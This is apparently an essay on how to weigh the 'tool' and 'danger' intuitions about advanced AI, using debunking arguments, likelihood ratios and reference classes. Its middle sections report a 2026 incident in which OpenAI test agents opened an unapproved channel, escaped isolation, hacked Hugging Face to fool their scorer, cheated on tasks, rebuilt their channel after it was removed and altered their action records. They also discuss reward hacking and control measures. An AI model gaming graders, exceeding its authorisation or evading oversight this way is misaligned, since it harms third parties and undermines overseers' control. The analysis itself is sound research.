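Even experts are skilled at only some of the tasks in their field. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, because a lucky guess and a trained judgement can feel the same. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise ignoring an expert's confidence and asking instead what she had the chance to learn.

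### What people learned the two intuitions from

Programmers learn about ordinary software under nearly ideal conditions. A missing bracket can stop a program within seconds, and running the program again with the same input usually produces the same fault. After twenty years, a programmer has had such feedback thousands of times, so her sense of what ordinary programs do deserves a lot of trust. But she traced every bug to an instruction somebody had written, so she learned even from failures that programs do what people tell them to, which was true of the programs she worked on.

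People learn about stronger rivals from playground bullies, aggressive dogs, competing firms and bad bosses. The feedback is often quick and painful, but nobody survives the worst encounters to learn from them, so people know about those mainly from history. History books give more space to conquests than to long periods when a strong country left a weak one alone. Fear can also lead people to avoid the experiences that would correct it. For example, a child who avoids every large dog never finds out that most of them are friendly.

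Evolution may have made such fears too strong as well. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares them to smoke detectors, which people set to go off too often because a false alarm does much less harm than a fire. If running away uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, and being caught by a predator does harm equal to losing 100 units, the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. It could then be wrong up to 99 times out of 100 and still be well adapted. On this account, an ancestral fear is evidence that danger is possible, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is.

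Hardly anyone has long experience with agents that outmatch people at nearly everything, let alone clear feedback on how they behave when nobody can restrain them. Both intuitions therefore rely on experience with other things. One compares these agents to ordinary software. They are software, and chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without doing anything except play chess. But people who trust ordinary software have mostly dealt with programs they could inspect and switch off. The other intuition compares the agents to stronger rivals, which can also outwit us, though the rivals people learned to fear were animals and other people, who needed to eat and feed their families.

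The tool intuition comes from better training than the danger intuition, but that training was on systems that outmatch people only at narrow tasks, while the danger intuition was trained on things that do outmatch the people or animals facing them. Neither intuition has a clear advantage until we know which resemblance matters.

### The story against the danger intuition

People feared artificial creatures long before anyone built a computer. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and in the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", robots kill nearly everyone. Films such as *The Terminator* made the idea familiar to millions. Someone who thinks about advanced AI therefore has a vivid picture of machines rising up, but no equally vivid picture of a machine that works properly for fifty years, because few people would pay to see a film about one.

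Andreessen argues for this explanation in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He traces the fear back to the Greek myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods and suffered for it. He also compares people who warn about AI to an apocalyptic cult and says that some of them are paid to worry. In their 2019 article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador blame anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in things that aren't human. They argue that intelligence helped our ancestors dominate one another, so people expect anything intelligent to want power.

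There is good evidence that people see minds where there are none. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people. There is less evidence that films lead people to believe AI will escape control. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in 2018 that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed robots were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people who already disliked such weapons may have chosen to watch the films, and opposing a weapon is different from believing that AI will escape control.

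Other evidence doesn't fit this story well. In the study of metaphors by Cheng and colleagues, people came to see AI as both more human-like and warmer, so anthropomorphism may make them trust AI rather than fear it. Religious hopes can have the same effect. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci finds apocalyptic themes mostly in writers who look forward to a paradise where human minds live on in computers. Some people on the danger side have also tried to guard against the influence of fiction. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky warned readers not to treat films like *The Terminator* as evidence about AI.

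### The story against the tool intuition

For as long as most people have been alive, computers have waited for instructions and carried them out. Someone who has owned a dozen such computers expects the next one to work the same way. Bertrand Russell described a chicken that learned to expect food from the man who fed it every day, until he wrung its neck. All those feedings had taught the chicken nothing about why the man kept chickens. Similarly, someone could use spreadsheets for forty years without learning anything about agents that choose their own steps.

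Alan Turing suspected that pride was also involved. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wrote that people like to think humans are superior to the rest of creation, and that intellectuals may resist the idea of thinking machines most strongly because they value thinking so highly. A different kind of pride may affect people who build AI. Bengio wrote in 2023 that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work could do great harm, and that he had earlier been reluctant to face the possibility himself.

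Engineers whose salary and shares depend on selling AI also have a financial reason to hope that it is safe. In a 2025 interview, Hinton said that most people at the big AI companies were playing down the risk in public. They might do that without believing what they say, but an interest can also shape sincere belief. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe how something like self-interest first makes a person favour a conclusion, and then biases her search for reasons to believe it and her judgement of those reasons. She ends up with real arguments and may never notice what made her look for them.

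There is good evidence that habit can narrow people's thinking. The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. When Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952, 86% of people solved the problem when the box started empty, but only 41% did when it held the tacks. Seeing the box used as a container made it harder to think of it as a shelf.

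The evidence about money is weaker. In Field's survey, industry employees agreed slightly more than academics with two of the tool cluster's statements and slightly less with the third, about turning AI off. The industry group was probably small, so these gaps may be due to chance. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A critic can answer that frightening people is good advertising for a powerful product. But if money explains both why companies deny the danger and why they warn of it, it does little to explain why only some people have the tool intuition.

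### Why matching stories cancel

Each story is plausible enough to convince the other side, so the stories do little to settle the dispute. Suppose that exactly one of the two AI claims is true and that each is equally likely. Suppose also that a person has a 60% chance of forming an intuition if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false (these numbers are invented). The newcomer meets two people who formed their views separately, one with the danger intuition and one with the tool intuition. Each intuition is twice as likely to form if it is true as if it is false, so the two cancel out and leave her at even odds.

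Now someone convinces her that films produce the danger intuition, so that people have a 45% chance of forming it whether or not it is true. That intuition is no longer evidence, and the tool intuition alone gives odds of 2 to 1 for the tool claim, a probability of about 67%. Then someone else convinces her that habit produces the tool intuition in the same way. Now neither intuition is evidence, and she is back at even odds. A person who tells her only one of these explanations can therefore mislead her even if that explanation is true.

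### When a debunking story counts

A debunking story can break the tie if it is better supported than the story on the other side. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses an example from Christensen to show what a good charge of bias looks like. You are at a school music contest and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you discover that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably give his opinion less weight, because three things are true:

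1. **The cause operates.** Parents tend to overrate their own children's performances.
2. **It would operate whether or not the belief were true.** The father would probably prefer Aksel even if Aksel had played worse.
3. **It does not equally affect the critic.** You have no child in the contest.

The father's opinion could still be credible if he were, as Ballantyne imagines, a professional judge at such contests with special training in avoiding bias towards his own students. Anyone who accuses another person of bias should therefore look for things that might counteract it, but people rarely do. For instance, a critic who says that programmers are complacent should check whether any of them have spent years in computer security looking for ways that software can fail.

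Critics often get the third condition wrong. If the cause also affects the critic, the charge will, as Ballantyne puts it, "explode in our hands". An engineer with shares in an AI company has a financial interest in believing that AI is safe, and a campaigner paid to warn about AI has a financial interest in believing that it is dangerous. If either argues that money makes the other's opinion worthless, the same argument applies to their own. Films, by contrast, presumably push everyone in the same direction, so they can't explain why people disagree if both sides have seen the same ones.

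Looking inward is a poor way to check the third condition. Psychologists have found that most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency called the bias blind spot. We judge other people's bias by what they do but look for our own in our thoughts, where most biases leave no trace. We also tend to assume that we see things as they are, so we suspect bias in anyone who disagrees. In one experiment, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than students who supported it did.

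Ballantyne compares us to a pilot flying high enough for thin air to affect her judgement. Like Christensen in his imagined drug trial, she can't reassure herself by redoing her calculations, so she needs an oxygen meter. For the AI intuitions, the nearest thing to a meter is a study by people with no stake in the result. Researchers could ask engineers about both AI claims before some of them join AI companies, and again a year later. A new employee who becomes less worried may simply have learned more about the systems, so the researchers should compare colleagues who do the same work, some with shares in the company and some without. If only the shareholders become less worried, money is probably the cause. The researchers could also follow people who take jobs in AI safety to see whether they become more worried than volunteers who do similar work.

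### One comparison worked through

Anthropomorphism and habit are a fair pair to compare, since an experiment supports each of them in general.

| Step | Anthropomorphism causes the danger intuition | Habit causes the tool intuition |
|---|---|---|
| The cause affects people in general | Evidence: students saw living things in moving triangles | Evidence: people overlooked a new use for a box of tacks |
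| It affects how they judge AI | Some evidence: people increasingly use human-like metaphors for AI | Conjecture |
| It pushes them towards this intuition | Conjecture, with some evidence against it: people also see AI as warm | Conjecture: long use also shows people how often software fails |
| It would do so whether or not the intuition is true | Evidence for triangles, which have no intentions, but conjecture for AI | Conjecture, but a strong one: spreadsheets would have obeyed us either way |
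| It affects one side more than the other | Conjecture: people on both sides see minds in things | Conjecture: many people on the danger side are programmers too |

Neither story has evidence for every step. Suppose the newcomer still wants a rough comparison and sets aside the last row, where the two stories are equally weak. She accepts the first row for both stories and guesses a probability for each of the three middle rows, assuming the steps above it are correct. For anthropomorphism she chooses 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, which multiply to about 0.32. For habit she chooses 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, which multiply to about 0.45. So she finds the story against the tool intuition a little more believable.

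She can apply these figures to the earlier example by averaging the case where a story is right with the case where it is wrong. A person then has about a 55% chance of forming the danger intuition if it is true and 35% if it is false, a ratio of about 1.6. For the tool intuition, the chances are 53% and 37%, a ratio of about 1.45. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives odds of about 1.1 to 1 for the danger claim, or a probability of 52%.

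That small lead depends on the newcomer's guess that there is only a 0.4 chance that anthropomorphism makes people fear AI rather than trust it. If she had chosen 0.8, the probability of the danger claim would have been about 47%, and the tool claim would have been slightly ahead. To replace this guess with evidence, researchers could describe the same AI system to two groups, give it a name and a friendly manner in only one description, and see which group worries more about losing control of it.

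## Comparing the mechanism behind each intuition with what AI systems have done

Sailors in Britain used to say that a red sky at night means good weather. Most of them learned the saying from other sailors, so their belief in it is weak evidence that it is true. Knowing how the weather works is more helpful. In Britain it usually comes from the west, and a sunset looks reddest when the light passes through dry, dusty air, so a red evening sky suggests that dry air is on its way. This explanation supports the saying in Britain, but it also implies that the saying will fail in the tropics, where the weather usually comes from the east.

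The second half of the explanation test treats the AI intuitions the same way. We set aside why people have an intuition and look for an account of how AI works that supports what they believe. Then we check whether that account predicted anything.

A prediction counts most if someone made it before the event and the rival account implied that the event was less likely. People can stretch almost any account to fit something that has already happened.

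### How trained agents might escape control

The account behind the danger intuition begins with training. Developers have a model attempt tasks, then score the results and adjust the model so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. If the model finds a shortcut that scores as well as doing the task, training reinforces the shortcut too. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which a program learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

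Companies also want agents that can finish long, difficult tasks. An agent that stops at the first obstacle gets no reward in training, so training favours agents that look for a way round. An agent is goal-directed, as the term is used here, if it selects actions because they lead towards a result, which doesn't require feelings or wishes.

The account ends with AI agents competing with their supervisors for control. If the theory of instrumental convergence is right, almost any task gives an agent reasons to avoid interruption and gather resources, so agents that plan better than their supervisors might compete with them and win.

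Evidence for the early parts of this account doesn't establish the last part. Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 0.6 probability that training produces goals nobody intended. If it does, she thinks there is a 0.7 probability that agents pursue those goals persistently, and if they do, a 0.3 probability that they take control from people. The probability of all three is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.13. If new evidence raises each of the first two figures to 0.95, the total rises to about 0.27. It can't rise above 0.3 until she learns something about the last part.

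These figures apply only to a loss of control. The first two links may be enough for a serious accident.

### How people might keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest account on the tool side. It depends on what people and institutions do with a technology after someone invents it, not on programs following their code line by line.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole buildings around electric power. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) summarises the essay as placing AI in a line with electricity, the car and the internet.

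Slow adoption gives people time to choose uses and correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI system will have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a system that badly misreads its instructions would fail long before it was given an important task. They also distinguish a system's capabilities from its power. Engineers can limit a very capable system's power by restricting its access, monitoring it, and installing fail-safes. Companies have their own reasons to do this, and regulators can require it.

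In a September 2025 follow-up guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Nobody foresaw most of the internet's effects on society, yet people shaped those effects through ordinary laws, products and habits.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues against Narayanan and Kapoor's account, predicting that the success of AI agents will jump once the environments they work in pass a certain threshold. It says that a smooth rise would support Narayanan and Kapoor and weaken its own case. Another critic, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that people cannot treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects.

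Both objections are about the pace of change. The account makes a weaker prediction about how a single agent will behave inside the company that built it, because nobody has adopted that agent yet.

### Design and emergence on a podcast

Opponents in the AI debate rarely state their mechanisms this clearly. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to extract them from 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that often deal with AI. The episodes ran from 2018 to April 2025 and included 408 speakers.

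Language models did most of the analysis. Two separately summarised each guest's views on AI and broke the arguments into premises, and a third compared and merged the results. The models labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral, sorted the premises into five types, and added any premise that an argument needed but the guest had left out.

On human extinction, the models found 26 optimistic conclusions and 43 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, which gave 1,118 pairs, and the models found a real disagreement in 1,072. In each pair they then looked for the root of the disagreement, the earliest conflict that did not follow from another.

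| Type of premise at the root | Share of disagreements | Share expected from how common the type is |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 37% | 28% |
| What will happen | 27% | 15% |
| What is already the case | 19% | 38% |
| What a word means | 17% | 4% |
| What is good or bad | 1% | 15% |

People on opposite sides hardly ever disagreed first about values. They disagreed first about definitions more than four times as often as the researchers expected, which supports writing a dispute down before trying to settle it.

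Truong and colleagues then grouped the disagreements about causes into 63 questions and 12 themes, and saw the same opposition in every theme. One side treats AI as something people design, and the other as something that emerges from a process people don't fully control. LeCun, for example, held that people can control AI's behaviour through design, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy held that nobody can control a superintelligence. One of Yampolskiy's premises was that modern AI emerges from complex training that people understand poorly, and the account behind the danger intuition starts from the same premise.

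Truong and colleagues conclude that optimists argue from known facts, while pessimists argue from mechanisms to predictions about the future. Claims about what is already the case made up 48% of the optimists' premises, while the pessimists relied more on causes and forecasts. But a good safety record supports a forecast only if the future is like the past, and a mechanism supports one only if it really operates.

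The study has several weaknesses:

- The guests were prominent people rather than a random sample, and about 88% of those who discussed AI risk were men.
- Nearly 96% of the arguments had at least one unstated premise, and speakers left about half of all causal premises unstated. Some of the roots are therefore conflicts between sentences that neither guest spoke.
- In earlier work, two of the three researchers found that language models blame differences over causes too often. That would inflate the largest category in the table.
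- All the pairs come from 69 conclusions, so one unusual argument can appear in up to 43 pairs.
- The figures don't quite fit together. A share of 37% of 1,072 pairs is about 395, but the researchers grouped 518 disagreements about causes.

They also describe their work as a map of what people say, and don't judge who is right. The map is still useful, because "design or emergence" describes the dispute better than "tool or danger". It also suggests where to look for evidence. Truong and colleagues think research can narrow the possibilities on whether safeguards will work, but not settle the question. They expect evidence to help much less in deciding whether the risk comes from people's misuse or from advanced AI itself.

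### What each account predicts about disobedient agents

Agents that act outside their instructions offer the best available comparison, since the two accounts lead us to expect somewhat different things.

| Question | If people keep control by ordinary means | If training produces agents that escape control |
|---|---|---|
| When will agents act outside their instructions? | Mostly when people design a task badly or remove safeguards | Whenever it helps to finish a task, even without an obvious human mistake |
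| What will they be trying to achieve? | The task in front of them | The task, and also access and resources that help with many tasks |
| Will ordinary safeguards stop them? | Yes, if people switch them on and maintain them | Often at first, and less often as agents improve |

Neither side agreed to this table before the summer of 2026, so a match with what AI systems have done is weaker evidence than a correct forecast made in advance. The two accounts also agree on much. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, so a single disobedient agent does not refute their account.

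### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find security weaknesses in software. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. But some of them found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

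OpenAI then let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had mistakenly given many of these agents an impossible task. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

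According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had already obtained the required answers by cheating, but they wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had done so. OpenAI confirmed that its scorer did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from days of further work.

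In transcripts that came out in August, some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and then continued. Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents using the channel as the attack grew, over 90% soon joined it. One agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code, until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Earlier reports had made the agents sound oblivious. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

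Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that words such as "wanting" and "thinking" bring in assumptions about sentience. She is right that they can, but we can describe the recorded messages, plans and break-ins without using those words or deciding whether an agent wants anything.

### Negligence or bad training?

Critics on the tool side attribute the incident to human decisions. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says the company neglected very basic engineering that would have prevented the incident. She thinks the company benefits from talk of autonomous machines because it makes the product sound powerful and takes the blame off its makers. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, who makes the similar point that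 people set a test that rewarded reaching an objective and deliberately relaxed some of the normal security controls.

OpenAI's documents support much of this. Its staff had noticed unapproved messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related failure in early July did not understand what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also states that the safeguards on its public products, which nobody had switched on in this case, would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

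The danger side can accept these facts and reply that they explain how the agents were able to attack, but not why they did. Nobody told the agents to break into another company, and OpenAI describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed, but it is the process the danger side describes.

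The agents also got around some controls that were switched on. After the July failure, OpenAI's staff blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the affected system, which wiped out the agents' message channel. Within days, agents had made a new one and were back on the internet. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reports that Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents, so one company's carelessness does not fully explain the problem.

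The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from a term the sociologist Charles Perrow introduced in 1984. Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults will sometimes combine into disasters, however careful the operators are. Calling the incident a normal accident makes it sound less like a machine rebellion. But the term should not reassure people who rely on ordinary engineering much, because Perrow thought extra safety devices can make such systems more complex and thereby create new ways to fail.

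The two readings are largely compatible. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. But the readings have different implications for stronger agents. If negligence was the main cause, better engineering should keep those agents in check, whereas if training was, the agents will keep finding gaps that engineers have missed.

Judging between them is hard, partly because most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The company asked the outside researchers to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that it did not cover how effective the safeguards were. So nobody independent has confirmed that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have caught the attack.

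OpenAI could also gain from either story, since it can fix an ordinary engineering fault, and frightening agents are good advertising. A Lawfare article applies historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to warnings that also work as marketing, but it does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack.

### How often agents misbehave

A dramatic incident shows that something can happen, but not how often. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 agents on the channel were at most about 6% of those OpenAI launched. We can't conclude that the rest were obedient, because many of them may never have been given an impossible task or come across the channel.

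Repeated trials give a better idea of frequency because they include the cases where nothing goes wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. These occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. The tool side can point out that the other 92% had none. The danger side can answer that a company may run an agent millions of times. It can add that a bank would not employ a clerk who exceeded his authority on one working day in twelve.

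In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests it had not reliably stayed within the scope that people had authorised. This case also gives each side some evidence. Two months after the Hugging Face incident, and despite strong reasons to fix the problem, OpenAI had still not trained it out of its newest model. But its staff found the problem before release and gave up the launch, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to behave.

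### Which parts of each intuition the evidence reaches

Each intuition rests on several claims, and the evidence from 2026 bears on some of them much more than others.

| Claim | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training can produce behaviour that nobody intended | Strong support |
| Agents pursue results persistently, past obstacles | Strong support, over several days |
| Agents compete with people for control | Weak and mixed |
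| People decide what AI does | Mixed: people chose the test, but not the attack |
| Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes | Hardly any, because the agents were not yet on sale |
| Ordinary engineering keeps agents under control | Mixed: isolation failed, but monitoring eventually caught the agents |

The evidence on competition for control does not fit either side well. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and passwords that might help the group, which is roughly what the danger side expects. But other agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing, to gain information for the rest, which counts against any simple prediction that agents will try to stay switched on. Agents also tried to alter the records of their actions, but the investigators found that the agents were nearly always trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely seemed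 motivated to deceive people.

The evidence on adoption shows a gap in the tool side's account. Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers and regulators to demand proof of reliability before they rely on a system. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the attack. Slow adoption can't protect anyone from a system that its maker is still testing. The tool side could fill this gap by extending ordinary rules to what companies do internally, as governments do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. That would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, but companies or governments would have to do it, because slow adoption won't make it happen.

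None of this evidence directly tests agents that outmatch people. The agents in July were very good at finding security weaknesses, but they misunderstood how their own test worked, got in each other's way, and lost their access once people noticed them. Agents that outmatch people might avoid these mistakes. They might also have no need to cheat, since fewer tasks would be too hard for them.

So both sides have to extrapolate. The danger side expects the same tendencies in agents that people can no longer catch. The tool side expects controls to improve along with the agents, as locks improved along with burglars' tools. More thorough investigations would help a little. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants them to answer, including whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.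 But even a full answer would only be about existing agents. The only direct test would be to build agents that outmatch us and see what they do, but the two sides' dispute is about whether anyone can do that safely.

### Choosing a comparison in advance

When people can't test something directly, they often compare it with past cases. The group of cases they use is called a reference class, and the answer can depend heavily on which one they choose. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any person or event belongs to countless classes. An insurer estimating how likely a 50-year-old man is to reach 80 can look at men his age, smokers, or people who cycle to work, and each group gives a different figure.

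In the AI dispute, each side tends to pick the class of past cases that supports its view. LeCun told Fridman that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements, and he expects the same for AI. The concerned forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought of species that died out after humans arrived. Truong and colleagues found the same dispute over jobs. About 70% of the disagreements they examined about the causes of unemployment from AI were over whether the history of earlier technologies is a reliable guide.

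In an invented example, the tool side lists 20 major technologies, none of which took control away from people. The danger side lists 20 encounters between a much more capable species or society and a weaker one, and in 15 of them the weaker one lost control of its future. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace converts these counts into probabilities by adding one imaginary case of each outcome. The probability of losing control is then 1/22, or about 5%, for the tool side and 16/22, or about 73%, for the danger side. Both calculations are correct, and the difference comes entirely from which class of past cases each side chose.

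A fairer procedure has four steps:

1. **Start from the mechanism.** Each side says which features of AI it thinks will decide the outcome, and then includes only cases that share them. Being made in a factory is probably irrelevant, whereas being able to find a way round a safety check is not.
2. **Fix the list before counting.** Someone who remembers conquests more easily than peaceful neighbours will otherwise leave out the neighbours, and someone who thinks of successful inventions will leave out the ones that poisoned people.
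3. **Try each class on a question whose answer people already know.** A class that would have misled us about the agents of 2026 deserves less trust about later ones.
4. **Keep every class that survives.** If two reasonable classes give very different figures, report both.

Both favourite comparisons do badly on the first step, because a jet engine doesn't look for ways around its own safety checks and an extinct mammal didn't design or train the humans who replaced it. They do little better on the third. Someone relying on ordinary software would not have expected hundreds of programs to join an attack that nobody ordered, and someone relying on rival species would not have expected agents to sacrifice their own runs to fool a marking scheme.

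A less dramatic class fits the events better: people and programs rewarded according to a score. Teachers drill pupils for the exam when schools judge them by exam results, salespeople on commission sell products their customers don't need, and the program in the boat race went round in circles. Using this class, we would have expected reward hacking, and more of it when a task can't be done honestly.

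But in nearly all these cases, whoever set the score could eventually notice the problem and change it. The cases therefore support a forecast that AI agents will cheat often, but give little guidance about agents that can stop people from changing the score.

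## Combining the tests, and acting if the tie remains

The four tests can favor different intuitions. One intuition may be more stable when the wording changes while the other has a better explanation, and anyone who wants an overall answer then has to decide how much weight to give each result.

A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of a result if one claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the other claim is true. For example, if a medical test comes out positive for 80% of people who have an illness and 20% of people who don't, a positive result has a ratio of 4 to 1 for the illness. A person who starts with some odds between two claims multiplies them by the ratio for each result:

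new odds = starting odds × first ratio × second ratio × …

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/4. A ratio of 1 to 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so a test that someone trusts only a little should get a ratio close to 1 to 1. The starting odds can come from the earlier formula for conflicting confidences, and in a real tie they are about even.

### Fixing the ratios before looking

Someone who picks her ratios after seeing the results will be tempted to give the largest ones to the tests her own side won. It is safer to work in this order:

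1. List the tests.
2. Write down the possible results of each test, with a ratio for each result.
3. Note which results could have the same cause.
4. Look at the results, and multiply.

For the reframing test, a newcomer might write the following before anyone runs the survey. The numbers are invented.

| Result | Probability if the tool claim is true | Probability if the danger claim is true | Ratio |
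|---|---|---|---|
| The danger intuition changes more | 45% | 30% | 1.5 to 1 for tool |
| The tool intuition changes more | 30% | 45% | 1.5 to 1 for danger |
| No clear difference | 25% | 25% | 1 to 1 |

Each column of probabilities has to add up to 100%. If one result is more likely when the tool claim is true, some other result must be less likely. A person whose ratios all favour the tool claim has therefore made an arithmetic mistake or designed a test that the other side can't win.

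Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent once we know which claim is true. Suppose the tool intuition does well on both reframing and reflection, and each result has a probability of 60% if the tool claim is true and 30% if the danger claim is. Each ratio is 2 to 1, so the product is 4 to 1. But perhaps the people in both studies were programmers who made up their minds twenty years ago, and people with views that settled will pass both tests. Then the probability of getting both results is still 60% if the tool claim is true and 30% if the danger claim is, so the correct combined ratio is 2 to 1. If the overlap is only partial, she can estimate the ratio for the second result given the first. If that ratio is 1.2 to 1, the total is 2.4 to 1.

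The independence and explanation tests can also overlap. If many people worry about AI because they have read about instrumental convergence, their intuition depends on a disputed theory, which also helps explain why they have it. That dependence should count under only one test.

### Two readers and one difference

Clara and Felix are invented newcomers who start from even odds and agree about everything except the explanation test.

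| Test | Clara | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing | 1.5 to 1 for tool | 1.5 to 1 for tool |
| Reflection | neutral | neutral |
| Independence | 1.2 to 1 for danger | 1.2 to 1 for danger |
| Explanation | 3 to 1 for danger | 2 to 1 for tool |
| Odds of danger | 2.4 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Probability of danger | about 71% | about 29% |

Ratios for danger multiply the odds of danger, and ratios for tool divide them. Clara's calculation is 1.2 × 3 / 1.5 = 2.4, and Felix's is 1.2 / (1.5 × 2) = 0.4. Both percentages assume that one of the two claims is true. If Clara leaves 5% for the possibility that neither is true, her 71% becomes about 67%.

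Clara and Felix have read the same reports about the Hugging Face incident. Clara gives most weight to the hundreds of agents that joined an attack nobody had ordered. She thinks the whole record is three times as likely if agents that outmatch people will be dangerous. Felix gives more weight to the safeguards OpenAI had left off and to the model it later decided not to release. He thinks the record is twice as likely if people can keep such agents doing what people intend.

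Without the explanation test, both would have odds of 1.2 / 1.5, or 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%. That test alone raises Clara's probability to 71% and lowers Felix's to 29%, so they can stop arguing about wording and reflection. Clara would return to even odds if she lowered her explanation ratio from 3 to 1.25.

They can also look for the part of the record they disagree about. If they disagree about whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have stopped the attack, outside researchers could repeat the July test in a sealed system with those safeguards switched on. Clara and Felix should each write down beforehand the ratio they would give each outcome.

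### How the calculation goes wrong

The most tempting mistake is to choose the criteria after seeing which side they favour. If four worthless tests each favour a side at random, at least two will favour the tool side 11 times out of 16. Someone who reports two of these at 1.5 to 1 each, and finds reasons to drop any that went the other way, gets odds of 2.25 to 1 for the tool claim from no evidence. A warning sign is that nobody mentioned the reason for dropping a test until its result came in. It also helps to ask the person who dropped it whether they would have kept it if it had gone the other way.

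Another mistake is to test only the opponent's intuition. A programmer might find out which films frightened the danger side and show that their answers depend on the word "agent", but never ask where his own answers came from or whether they change with the wording. Even if all his results are right, he can't know whether testing his own intuition would produce results that cancel them. If he lists the results in two columns, one for each intuition, he will see that one column is empty.

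False precision is harder to avoid, because every ratio here is partly a guess. Clara might admit that her reframing ratio could be anything from 1 to 2 for tool, her independence ratio from 1 to 1.5 for danger, and her explanation ratio from 1.5 to 4 for danger. Her lowest odds for danger are then 1.5 × 1 / 2, or 0.75 to 1, and her highest are 4 × 1.5 / 1, or 6 to 1. Her 71% could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 86%. If a person can't explain why she chose 3 rather than 2, she should give the range. If the range includes 50%, as Clara's does, the tests have not broken the tie.

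### Moving together or staying put

Clara and Felix now compare answers. They have read the same material, and each considers the other as careful and well informed as themselves. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers and disagree about what the peers should do next.

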